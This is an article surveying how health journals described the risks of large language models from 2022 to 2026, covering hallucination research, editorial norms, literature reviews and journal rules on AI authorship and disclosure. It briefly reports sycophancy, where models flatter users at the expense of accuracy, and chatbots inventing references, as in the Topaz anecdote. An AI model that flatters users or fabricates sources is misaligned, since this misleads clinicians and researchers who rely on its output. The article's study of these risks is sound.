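# How medical, nursing and public health journals described the risks of large language models after 2022

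## Health journals, opinion articles and threat models

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text in response to a prompt. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product built on an LLM, on 30 November 2022. It gained more than a million users within days and 100 million within two months, according to Reuters figures cited in *Opportunities and risks of ChatGPT in medicine, science, and academic publishing* (Homolak, 2023). Clinical, nursing and public health journals took up the subject almost at once and went on to publish hundreds of editorials, commentaries, viewpoints and letters about what LLMs might do to patients, the health professions and medical science. Many of these appeared before anyone had run an experiment on the harm they discussed.

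### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, describe two stages in building such a model. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of existing text well, and it picks up the errors and prejudices in that text along with the facts. In fine-tuning, they adjust it again, typically using human ratings, so that it follows instructions and gives helpful replies. A known side effect of fine-tuning is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

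Next-token prediction does not check sentences against facts, so a language model produces true and invented statements by the same process and in equally fluent prose. Hallucination is the usual name for fluent output that is false or made up, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

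Errors in training text only partly explain hallucination, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They note that anyone can use a text generator to classify statements as valid or invalid, by checking whether it gives each one a high enough probability. If the resulting classifier makes mistakes, the generator must make them too, at roughly twice the rate or more. Spelling is easy to classify because it follows recurring patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that the share of such facts on which a model hallucinates just after pre-training is at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every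 birthday in the text was correct. It makes few errors on capital cities, which appear many times. Medicine has many facts that, like birthdays, follow no pattern, and Sharpton and colleagues think that hallucination is more common on obscure topics, though they call the evidence unsettled.

Later training removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how developers score their models. Most standard tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

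Sources disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Sharpton and colleagues call it an inherent consequence of generating plausible text. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web page about the research, says it is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion and employed three of the 2025 paper's four authors. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Sharpton and colleagues describe the bare text predictor, while OpenAI describes a finished product whose developers have rewarded it for saying it does not know.

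The products have also changed since the first articles about them. *ChatGPT, large language models, and artificial intelligence in medicine and health care* (Kantor, 2023), a one-page primer for clinicians, described a version of ChatGPT whose training data stopped in September 2021. Current assistants commonly search the web, open documents and run code. Sharpton and colleagues note that these tools change which mistakes are likely but do not eliminate them, because a model that finds a real paper can still misread it.

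### Editorials, commentaries, viewpoints and letters

Besides research, medical journals publish opinion articles, which include editorials, commentaries, viewpoints, essays and letters. These labels mean different things at different journals. At *The Lancet*, staff write the editorials as the voice of the journal and sign them "The Lancet" (*Information for Authors*, 2024). *The BMJ* usually commissions its editorials from outside. It asks for 800 words in a style that is journalistic but evidence based (*Article types and preparation*). *The Art of the Editorial* (van Teijlingen, Hundley and colleagues, 2022) points out that most journal editors are unpaid volunteers with another job, so they often invite an expert to write a guest editorial.

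A commentary usually responds to a recent paper, report or event. *The Lancet* limits commentaries to about 700 words and ten references, and commissions most of them. Viewpoints, personal views and essays allow more room to argue a case. Letters are the form most open to outsiders. *The Lancet* takes letters of up to 250 words in reply to something it has published and up to 400 on any other subject. Anyone can post a "rapid response" to an article on *The BMJ*'s website. The editors edit some of these and publish them as letters, which then appear in PubMed, the index that most medical researchers search.

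Opinion articles get lighter checking than research does, but readers can learn little from a label such as "letter" or "editorial" about how much lighter it was or who did it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations most leading medical journals follow, defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* allows a journal to publish without such review and makes the editor responsible for everything that appears. *The Lancet* does not usually send letters to reviewers. The US National Academy of Medicine has its own editorial board read the commentaries it publishes, and reserves outside review for longer discussion papers. SAMA Journals, which publishes the *South African Medical Journal*, offers to peer review editorials that it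 did not commission. *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus*, a study of how scientists used letters in an epidemic, describes practices ranging from full external review to a more limited reading by the editor.

Doctors still take these articles seriously because they appear in the same journals as clinical trials, and because the profession remembers cases in which a letter came before the studies. In December 1961, *The Lancet* published a short letter from the Australian obstetrician William McBride, who had seen severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide. The drug eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies in almost 50 countries. Under the ICMJE's *Correspondence*, editors may reject letters that are irrelevant, uninteresting or unconvincing, but they are responsible for publishing a range of opinion.

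An opinion article may thus be an early warning from someone close to the patient, or a quick piece on a fashionable subject. Van Teijlingen and colleagues advise writers of editorials to be short and topical and to make one clear, slightly controversial argument, and they recommend writing editorials as a career stepping stone. They mention that the last eight editorials in the *Nepal Journal of Epidemiology*, which several of them wrote for, were all about COVID-19. Writers of such short, topical pieces were bound to take up ChatGPT, and the format favours a sharp warning over a careful estimate of how likely the harm is.

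The published opinions are also not a fair sample of what clinicians thought. Many journals accept commentaries by invitation only, so editors choose who sets the agenda, as Shaw and Penders (2018) complain in *Gatekeepers of Reward*. Their evidence is thin (it comes from their own dealings with editors, some of whom had rejected their work), but journals' published rules support the point about commissioning. Rules on conflicts of interest further limit who can write. The BMJ bars authors with relevant financial ties to industry from its editorials, and counts any company with a financial or reputational interest in the topic as industry. The Lancet will not print a Comment by anyone who has worked for a relevant company, or held shares in one, in the past three years. For articles on LLMs, such rules protect readers from disguised advertising but also exclude most of the people who know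 from the inside how the companies build and test the models.

Homolak's editorial from February 2023 is typical of the early pieces. In a few pages, its single author, a pharmacologist in Zagreb, discusses the replacement of physicians, biased training data, legal liability, plagiarism and the flooding of journals with bad papers. The editorial cites 28 sources, but its statement that ChatGPT makes up references is based on one commentary in *Nature* and two posts on Twitter. The statement was correct, and in early 2023 there was often no better source to cite.

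### Framing and the four questions

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a problem to stress, and so of whom readers will hold responsible and what remedy will seem natural to them. A threat model is more explicit. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write down what an attacker might want and how the attacker might get it before they decide on defences. For harms in general, a threat model answers four questions:

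1. What causes the harm?
2. Who suffers it?
3. By what path does the cause reach the person who suffers?
4. Who should prevent it?

One ordinary dosing error begins when a hospital doctor handwrites an order for 1.0 mg of a drug for a child. The decimal point is faint, so the pharmacist reads 10 mg, and a nurse gives the child ten times the intended dose. The cause is a badly written number, with a needless zero that made the misreading possible. The error passes from the order sheet through the pharmacy to the bedside, where it harms the child, although either the pharmacist or the nurse might have stopped it.

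The fourth question is contentious because the facts do not settle it. The doctor could write more clearly, the pharmacist could check every dose against the child's weight, or the nurse could query an unusual dose. The hospital could replace handwriting with software that refuses a dose of 10 mg for a child of that size. What an inquiry recommends depends on how it frames the events. An inquiry that focuses on the nurse, who gave the injection, will probably recommend retraining, while one that focuses on the order sheet will recommend a new order sheet. Both could describe the events accurately and still leave the next child exposed to different dangers.

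The same questions apply to a warning about LLMs. Kantor worried that models hallucinate and that automation bias makes this worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it, and Kantor thought the confident tone of the output would increase it. The harm would come from a clinician believing false text, though Kantor only implied that a patient would suffer. Kantor expected future versions to fix the out-of-date training data, but otherwise relied on human oversight and "a human touch" to prevent harm. Kantor's primer places no explicit duty on the companies that make the models.

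### Patient safety and AI safety

Patient safety is the study of errors in health care and how organisations prevent them. It often deals with mundane errors, such as a wrong dose or an unread test result. Researchers assume that competent people will go on making mistakes, so they look for the working conditions that make mistakes likely and for defences that catch them before they reach the patient. Hospitals that follow their advice collect reports of accidents and near misses, investigate the serious ones, and change their routines, for instance by adding a checklist before surgery or a barcode that matches each drug to the right patient.

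AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from misuse, misaligned goals and loss of human control. Alignment, one of its main branches, means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Some of the field's best-known arguments concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but the field also covers other risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control, and systemic risks include those to the labour market and human autonomy.

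### From November 2022 to late 2026

The health journals' concerns came in overlapping phases. In the winter after ChatGPT's release, they wrote a great deal about machine authorship and fabricated references. During 2023, wrong medical answers, bias and misinformation became prominent concerns, and a few articles raised the risk of human extinction. By June 2024, The Lancet had rules on AI-assisted writing in its instructions to authors. In 2025, the journals paid growing attention to the loss of clinical skill and to users' emotional dependence on chatbots, which they discussed together with delusion and self-harm. In January 2026, the medical editors' committee, ICMJE, expanded its guidance on AI in publishing into a separate section. Hallucination remained a concern throughout. In November 2026, a review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education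 and healthcare*, gathered 21 sources, whose definitions of hallucination still differed. Five were empirical studies or model evaluations, and the other sixteen were reviews, conceptual papers and expert opinion.

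## What reviews of the early literature counted

Researchers began counting the articles about ChatGPT within three months of its release. Five reviews cover the literature up to the summer of 2023. According to these reviews, the literature was largely opinion, and its writers repeatedly mentioned false information, bias and plagiarism. The reviews are a poor guide to which of these worried the writers most, because each team sorted the articles differently and one left out plagiarism.

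### How much of it was opinion

Gödde, Nöhl and colleagues (2023), in *A SWOT (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) Analysis of ChatGPT*, searched PubMed on 1 April 2023 for all records from the previous four months containing the word "ChatGPT". They found 178 papers: 6 from December, 16 from January, 68 from February and 88 from March. They excluded 18, mostly because the authors had used ChatGPT to write the paper but had not written about it, and evaluated the other 160. Of these, 77 were editorials or letters and 43 were essays or commentaries, so three quarters were opinion articles. Four fifths of the 160 (128 papers) contained no empirical data.

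Journals published the papers quickly, in an average of 16 days among the third that gave the relevant dates. For the first four weeks, output on ChatGPT matched output on COVID-19 at the start of 2020, but after that there were more papers on COVID-19. Most of the writers were experienced, and the median first author had led five papers in the previous three years.

*The Application of ChatGPT in Medicine* (2024) is a scoping review, which maps the literature on a subject without grading its quality. It covers literature up to 16 August 2023 and searched six databases, including CINAHL, which indexes nursing journals. It excluded preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and kept 247 of 3,426 records. Editorials and letters made up 107 of the 247 (43%), close to the 48% that Gödde and colleagues found for the same two types. Experimental studies made up 12%.

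Barrington, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Rise of ChatGPT in Medical Research*, counted 267 peer-reviewed articles from four databases, including 91 letters and 81 editorials or commentaries. Their arithmetic is unreliable, since the article types they list add up to 256 and the exclusions they report would have left 164 articles. Opinion pieces still make up roughly two thirds of the sample whether the total is 267 or 256, and they too conclude that commentary initially outpaced controlled studies.

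Barrington and colleagues also looked at citations and found a median of one per article. Editorials and letters were the most common type among the 20 most-cited articles, but the top article, with 147 citations, reported a test of ChatGPT on the US medical licensing examination.

The *Annals of Biomedical Engineering*, *Cureus* and the *Aesthetic Surgery Journal* published the most articles in both samples, and over a fifth of those in the 247-paper review. Plastic surgery produced more articles than any other surgical specialty. Barrington and colleagues point out that the field is highly competitive and rewards publishing, which fits van Teijlingen and colleagues' advice to use editorials to advance a career. Only 7 of the 148 papers that named a discipline in the scoping review were from nursing, though a later scoping review looked specifically at nursing opinion.

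### Which concerns came up most

A SWOT analysis is a planning exercise from business in which people list strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Gödde and colleagues noted the conclusions of each article and sorted them under these four headings. Two authors did the first sorting, two others checked it, and a majority vote settled disagreements. They sorted 408 passages in total, of which 142 were weaknesses, 117 strengths, 81 threats and 68 opportunities. Strengths and opportunities together made up 45% of the passages, which suggests that the early writers were wary of ChatGPT but not hostile to it.

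The most common threats were plagiarism, hallucination, scientific misconduct and general ethical concerns. Hallucination here meant only making up sources, so the first three all concern the honesty of scientific papers, not the treatment of patients. This is partly because Gödde and colleagues set out to study ChatGPT's role in medical publishing. The most common weaknesses were limited abilities, inaccuracy, problems with citations and the need for an expert to check the output. An invented reference could therefore count as a weakness or a threat, depending on how the coders read the sentence describing it.

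For *ChatGPT Utility in Healthcare Education, Research, and Practice*, Sallam (2023) searched PubMed and Google Scholar up to 16 February 2023 and kept 60 records, including 20 preprints and 19 editorials or letters. The review counted records rather than passages, which makes its figures easier to interpret. Benefits appeared in 51 of the 60 records and concerns in 58.

| Concern | Records (of 60) | Share |
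|---|---|---|
| Any ethical concern, including bias, plagiarism and privacy | 33 | 55% |
| Incorrect information | 20 | 33% |
| Bias | 18 | 30% |
| Plagiarism | 14 | 23% |
| Wrong or inadequate references | 10 | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 10 | 17% |
| Legal issues | 7 | 12% |
| Knowledge that stops before 2021 | 6 | 10% |
| Spread of misinformation | 5 | 8% |
| Over-detailed text | 5 | 8% |
| Copyright | 4 | 7% |
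| Lack of originality | 4 | 7% |

Many of the records were not about patients, which may explain why only a third mentioned incorrect information. Benefits for academic writing appeared in 31 records and benefits for health care practice in 14. Sallam's checklist also had entries for declining clinical skill and a declining need for human expertise. The written results mention neither, though they include concerns that appeared in as few as four records.

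Some of the concerns may not have come from health professionals. Four of the 19 editorials and letters that Sallam reviewed reported a conversation with ChatGPT, on subjects such as resuscitation and the future of nursing. Sallam also covered academic writing, and so included editorials from *Science* and *Nature*, which are not health journals.

The scoping review of 247 papers found views on ethics in 149 of them and divided these views into 373 items (the published group totals add up to 376). The largest group, with 113 items, was "algorithmic ethics", which covered bias, lack of transparency and excessive reliance on data without human intervention. "Information ethics", which covered inaccuracy and limited knowledge, had 81 items, and legal matters such as patient privacy had 63. "Humanistic ethics", meaning honesty and the relationship between doctor and patient, had only 13. The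 review put hallucinations in a miscellaneous group of 16 items with misuse and energy consumption, although it counted inaccuracy under information ethics. The group totals alone therefore make hallucinations look like a minor concern.

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024), in *The Ethics of ChatGPT in Medicine and Healthcare*, covered a narrower subject. In July 2023 they searched databases and preprint servers for papers that mentioned both LLMs and ethics or morality. From 796 hits they kept 53 records, including 11 letters, 6 editorials and 3 comments. They excluded papers that dealt only with medical education, academic writing, authorship or plagiarism, reasoning that these problems are not specific to health care. This exclusion removed much of what had topped the list of threats a few months earlier.

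Haltaufderheide and Ranisch grouped arguments by theme and did not rank them by frequency. The recurrent concerns were bias and fairness, harm to patients, privacy, and lack of transparency. They considered the production of convincing but inaccurate text a concern distinctive to LLMs. They also found that writers were more critical of LLMs used by laypeople than of those used by professionals. Writers repeatedly proposed human oversight to prevent harm, but Haltaufderheide and Ranisch thought the real difficulty was defining acceptable oversight for each setting. They also argued that LLMs should be compared with the existing alternative, since unaided diagnosis is itself prone to error, and noted that writers had not examined the circumstances in which an LLM might do better or worse.

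### The limits of counting mentions

A count of mentions gives a passing clause the same weight as a whole article. Sallam's summaries include a letter on resuscitation that mentions only the risk that wrong information might have serious medical consequences, and an editorial in *Radiology* that lists hallucination, incomplete results, bias and research fraud, among other risks. Each adds one to the count for inaccuracy. Short opinion articles tend to cover many risks in a sentence or two each, so a concern can rank high because it is easy to list.

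The totals also mix evidence with conjecture. Gödde and colleagues gave passages from all types of article equal weight, and acknowledge that opinion pieces therefore outweighed research findings. Sallam's 20 records on incorrect information include some by authors who had tested ChatGPT and others by authors who expected it to make mistakes. These figures are useful for a history of opinion because they measure how often writers raised a subject, but they don't measure how often the harm occurred.

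All five reviews depended on what the databases contained and what the reviewers could read. Gödde and colleagues accepted papers in English and German and excluded only two because of language, which mainly reflects how few papers in other languages their PubMed search found. Sallam, who also used Google Scholar, excluded 32 of 280 records because they were not in English and another nine because they were behind a paywall. Chinese or Spanish medical journals could have discussed the risks differently without affecting any of these numbers. Sallam also screened and interpreted all the records alone, with no second reader to check the judgements.

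The reviews cover the same months and many of the same articles, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reviews would be. Sallam's review is one of the 53 records that Haltaufderheide and Ranisch analysed. An editorial from January 2023 could therefore enter their synthesis twice, once directly and once through Sallam's review.

### What reviews from 2025 and 2026 add

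The latest search in the five early reviews ended in August 2023, so these reviews cannot show whether the concerns changed as the products changed. Later reviews help only a little, because most exclude opinion articles.

The largest review is *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026), an umbrella review, or review of other reviews. The team updated its search in February 2026 and included 42 systematic reviews, among them Sallam's and Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's. It concluded that technical capability was the most frequently discussed concern, followed by ethical, legal and societal issues, then costs.

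That order depends on how Yarar and colleagues grouped their themes. Technical capability ranks first because it combines four themes, while the ethical and societal heading combines two. When the themes in their table are counted separately and added up across the professions, legal, ethical and safety concerns are the most common, appearing in 41 of the 42 reviews. Data quality and reliability appear in 39, human interaction and social impact in 28, and costs in 7.

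Yarar and colleagues used a standard checklist to rate the quality of the 42 reviews, and rated 40 "critically low" and two "low". Few reviews had a protocol written in advance or assessed the risk of bias in the studies they included. Many reported their sources so poorly that the team could not calculate how much the reviews overlapped.

The umbrella review appeared in May 2026, but 36 of the 42 reviews it covers date from 2023 or 2024, and none from 2026. Yarar and colleagues still list the September 2021 cut-off in ChatGPT 3.5's training data as a commonly mentioned problem. A concern can stay in reviews for years after the product that prompted it has changed.

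Fareed, Fatima and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, searched for papers up to June 2025 and classified the 27 they included by main ethical issue. Seven papers were mainly about bias and fairness, and four each were about safety, transparency and accountability. These counts don't show that bias had overtaken plagiarism and fabricated references as a concern, because the review excluded editorials, opinion pieces and anything behind a paywall, and 16 of the 27 papers came from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. The counts mainly reflect what computing researchers chose to study.

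Two other reviews suggest more continuity. *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, a 2025 analysis of leading work on LLMs, included 43 medical papers. Of these, 38 discussed ChatGPT's limitations, 18 discussed ethical considerations, and 21 measured its medical reasoning numerically. In 2026, *ChatGPT-related research in medical education* described a field that had moved on from examination tests to feedback, simulation and course design. The concerns it listed were already familiar in early 2023: accuracy, hallucination, bias, privacy, transparency, academic integrity and the need for human oversight.

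None of these later reviews repeats the early counts with newer opinion articles. They show that the original concerns persisted, but they could easily have missed any new concern that spread through editorials in 2025.

### News, social media and working doctors

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,773 English-language items about LLMs and health from December 2022 to December 2024, none of them journal articles. More than half (12,054) are Reddit posts, and the rest are YouTube and TikTok videos, news articles and press releases. The closest to journal articles are the 634 press releases, in which universities, medical centres and other organisations publicise their research findings.

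They used an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, to label each item for four kinds of risk. When people labelled 100 of the items as a check, the model scored 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so only large differences between the categories are meaningful. Risks to the "information ecosystem" were the most common in every channel and appeared in 79% of news articles, 76% of YouTube videos and 57% of press releases. These were mostly isolated cases of poor information, such as invented citations, biased answers or deepfakes. Risks to human-centred care, meaning damage to the relationships and support systems that care depends on, were the least common and appeared in 6% of Reddit posts and 3% of TikTok videos.

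The scoping review of 247 papers found a partly similar pattern in the early journal literature, with many items on bias and inaccuracy and few on the relationship between doctor and patient. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different categories. Public discussion and the journals may have differed more in tone. Public discussion was generally positive and became more so over the two years. Posts on TikTok and Reddit, where people talked most about using LLMs for mental health support, were the least likely to mention risks. By contrast, nearly all of Sallam's records raised at least one concern.

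It is harder to establish whether working doctors shared the views in the editorials. In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 600 physicians in 19 Chinese provinces between June and August 2024. They first interviewed 36 experts, mostly clinicians and ethicists, and turned the risks they described into statements for the physicians to agree or disagree with. The survey covered medical AI in general, including software that reads scans, rather than LLMs in particular.

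| Statement | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| Commercial use of patient data infringes rights | 76% |
| Misdiagnosis by AI leads to unclear accountability | 76% |
| Storing data for AI risks leaks | 73% |
| Flaws in algorithms cause bias in health care | 55% |
| AI treatment errors endanger lives | 52% |
| AI diagnostic errors delay treatment | 51% |
| AI threatens physicians' job security | 41% |

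More of these physicians agreed with statements about privacy and liability than with statements about medical error. In Sallam's sample, incorrect information came up almost three times as often as legal issues. The early articles may therefore have given less attention to liability than practising doctors would have wanted. The comparison is rough because the physicians only had to agree with a ready-made statement, while editorial writers had to think of a risk and write about it. The physicians were also volunteers from one country, recruited through hospitals, professional chat groups and colleagues, and were surveyed more than a year after the early editorials.

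Physicians with specialised training in AI were more concerned than untrained ones about misdiagnosis, privacy leaks and unclear liability. If people who write editorials about AI have studied it more than their colleagues, the journals may have expressed more worry than the average doctor felt. The journals expressed less concern than physicians did about the human side of care. More than two thirds of the physicians agreed that AI reduces doctors' emotional connection with patients, a subject that rarely appeared in the early counts.

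## Machine authorship and fabricated references

Medical editors worried first about what ChatGPT would do to their own journals. Their warning covers the four threat-model questions fairly clearly. The harm begins when a model produces false or copied text and an author submits it unchecked. Researchers and clinicians who rely on the article suffer first, and patients may suffer later. The harm spreads through citation when an invented reference gets past peer reviewers, a review author relies on the claim it was cited to support, and a clinical guideline committee relies on the review. The editors' rules made authors responsible for prevention and placed no duty on the companies that build the models.

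### ChatGPT on the byline

*Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education* (O'Connor, 2023) appeared online in the journal *Nurse Education in Practice* on 16 December 2022, sixteen days after ChatGPT's release. The editorial discussed how tools like ChatGPT could help nursing education and how they could be abused. O'Connor, of the University of Manchester, listed ChatGPT as second author and gave OpenAI's street address in San Francisco as its affiliation.

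On 6 February 2023, the journal published a correction, O'Connor's *Corrigendum to "Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education"*. It removed ChatGPT from the byline because a chatbot did not qualify as an author under the journal's guide for authors or the ethics policies of its publisher, Elsevier. According to iLovePhD's *Correction*, O'Connor still acknowledged that ChatGPT had made "a substantial contribution" to the writing and took full responsibility for the content.

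On the same day, *The Lancet Digital Health*, another Elsevier journal, published *Generating scholarly content with ChatGPT*, a comment by Liebrenz, Schleifer and colleagues (2023). They asked ChatGPT to write a comment for the journal on AI and publishing ethics, then asked it how the editors should handle AI-generated text, and printed the replies in an appendix. They thought ChatGPT might help researchers who do not write in English, but feared that it would spread misleading content through the medical literature and that a future paywall would disadvantage researchers in poorer countries. They end by asking whether the reader can be sure that humans wrote the piece. One conversation with a chatbot cannot show how often such text would be wrong or how often authors would submit it.

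The journal's own editors followed with *ChatGPT: friend or foe?* (2023). They noted that ChatGPT cites articles that do not exist, and warned that researchers and health officials might base decisions on false information. They also thought companies might train later models on ChatGPT's output, passing on its errors. The editors wanted better software for detecting AI text. In a test they reported, a detector beat human reviewers but flagged a genuine abstract as fake. Unusually, they also called for more oversight of how models are trained, which would put some of the burden on developers.

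On 31 January 2023, the editors of JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, explained a new policy in *Nonhuman "Authors" and Implications for the Integrity of Scientific Publication* (Flanagin, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2023). Under the policy, as excerpted in Healthcare Economist's *JAMA on whether AI can be included as a co-author on publications* (2023), the journal ruled out AI authors, made human authors responsible for anything a tool wrote, and asked them to report its use in the acknowledgments or methods.

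Other journals were stricter. *Science* banned all AI-generated text and images, but its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, expected to relax the ban, according to Discover's *From Cats to Chatbots*. He did so later in 2023. The revised policy, quoted in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025), allows authors to use AI if they declare it.

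### The argument from accountability

The editors' case against machine authors is short:

1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. A language model cannot be accountable.
3. Therefore a language model cannot be an author.

The first premise comes from ICMJE's criteria for authorship. Authors must approve the final version and agree to answer for all of it, so that someone will investigate if a reader questions a result. This is a convention, and a byline also gives credit. If credit were its only purpose, ChatGPT's "substantial contribution" to O'Connor's editorial would have been a reason to keep its name. Hosseini and colleagues mention that a few scholars still want journals to name AI systems as authors, but reject the idea because they think responsibility matters more.

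The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) gives the fullest defence of the second premise in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023). It points out that in most countries an author must be a legal person, and that a chatbot cannot understand a conflict-of-interest statement, has no legal standing to sign one, and has no affiliation independent of its developer. The point about understanding might weaken as models improve, but the legal points would not, because they concern what courts and employers can do to an author, not how well the author writes. However, the legal points do not fully support WAME's conclusion that only humans can be authors, since a company such as OpenAI is also a legal person and could sign a form.

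Researchers who die before publication are a problem for the first premise. They cannot answer questions about the paper, yet journals commonly keep their names on the byline. An editor could reply that the surviving authors answer for the work, but O'Connor could have answered for ChatGPT in the same way. The editor would also have to point out that the dead researcher accepted responsibility while alive, which ChatGPT could never do.

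The accountability argument helps less with a much more common case, in which a person submits a mostly model-written text under their own name without disclosing it. The paper has an accountable author, because that person can be blamed. But the argument makes accountability only a necessary condition for authorship, so it cannot settle whether someone who prompted the model, skimmed the text and signed it has done enough to count as an author. WAME addresses this separately by requiring that the content reflect the author's own data and ideas. A ban on machine authors also does nothing to slow people who use models to produce many papers. MDedge's *Is ChatGPT a friend or foe of medical publishing?* described a radiologist in Tennessee who had reportedly used ChatGPT to write 16 articles in four months, five of which had appeared in four journals.

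Authors who are accountable for a paper may still be unable to find a chatbot's mistakes. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University's nursing school, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references, knowing that chatbots make them up. A journal editor then queried one. Topaz told the Chinese journalist Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the chatbot had added a paper that did not exist.

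### How the rules grew

WAME published its first recommendations on chatbots on 20 January 2023 and replaced them on 31 May with the version it still displays, which has five rules. Only humans can be authors. Authors must say how they used a chatbot, and anyone who used one for analysis should report the full prompt, the time and date, and the version of the tool. Authors must also answer for what the chatbot produced. Editors and reviewers must declare their own use. In the fifth rule, WAME asks that editors have tools for detecting AI text, whether or not their journals can pay for them.

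ICMJE announced its first guidance on chatbots in the same month, and in January 2024 it added advice on acknowledging AI and using it in peer review. The current text, *Use of AI by Authors*, dates from January 2026. Authors must describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the manuscript, and may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failure to disclose "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". A companion page, *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, treats spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable but leaves the use of AI to generate content to be judged in context. It tells editors to ask authors about AI and warns that some authors will not disclose it even when asked.

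Most medical journals had some guidance on generative AI by mid-2024. *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing* (*BMC Medicine*, 2025) surveyed the websites of the 200 medical journals with the highest citation ranking and a random sample of 140 others. It counted a journal as having guidance even if the journal only referred authors to an outside body such as ICMJE or WAME. The last four rows of the table cover only journals that had their own guidelines and allowed authors to use AI.

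| Guidance | Top 200 journals | Sample of other journals |
|---|---|---|
| Any guidance for authors | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Any guidance for reviewers | 92.5% | 86.7% |
| Covers disclosure of AI use | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Covers whether AI can be an author | 91.9% | 95.8% |
| Covers checking AI output for errors | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Covers data analysis and interpretation | 32.5% | 16.7% |

Editors had therefore paid more attention to authorship and disclosure than to fact-checking. Nursing journals seem to have started later. In an earlier survey of 125 nursing journals, cited in the *BMC Medicine* study, fewer than 40% had explicit instructions on disclosing AI use.

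Journals' rules have since diverged. Some now let authors write with AI without disclosing it, according to Matsubara's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (2025). Matsubara, a Japanese obstetrician, objects that no one has tested how writing with AI affects doctors' ability to write and think, and that a drug with so little evidence behind it would not have passed a phase I trial.

JAMA tightened its rules on AI in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reported that JAMA authors may not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces, letters or online comments. They may still use standard writing tools without declaring them, according to the editing company Editage. JAMA would now refuse the kind of comment that Liebrenz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write, even if its use were fully disclosed.

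### Whether authors disclose

Few manuscripts submitted to medical journals disclose any use of AI. BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals and found that 5.7% disclosed using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026) reported a figure of 3.3% at the JAMA Network, where the most common declared use was correcting or refining the language.

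Surveys have put researchers' use of AI between 28% and 76%. The gap between these figures and the disclosure rates at journals suggests some concealment, but overstates it. The surveys count researchers who use AI at all, while the journals count manuscripts, and someone who occasionally uses a chatbot will also submit papers written without one. Some authors may also think that correcting grammar with AI does not need declaring. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a letter to JAMA, complains that scientists have not agreed on what counts as appropriate use of AI.

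AI-text detection software gives higher figures than the disclosures do. Matsubara cites a 2025 study in which the detector ZeroGPT flagged 16.7% of 3,374 orthopaedic papers published after ChatGPT's release. But detectors make mistakes, and a flag doesn't show whether a model wrote the paper or only tidied the English. No one has a reliable figure for how much of the biomedical literature is now machine-written.

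Hosseini and colleagues conclude that journals should stop requiring authors to disclose AI help with grammar, style and readability. They previously supported a compulsory rule, but now think that such help deserves no more credit than a spell-checker, and that a blanket statement that the author used ChatGPT doesn't help readers identify which sentences to distrust. They argue that editors don't need the information either, since no journal bans this kind of help, and that editors might hold it against authors who write in a second language. They also argue that no one can enforce the rule, because no one can reliably detect AI text. They propose a voluntary tick-box, visible only after publication.

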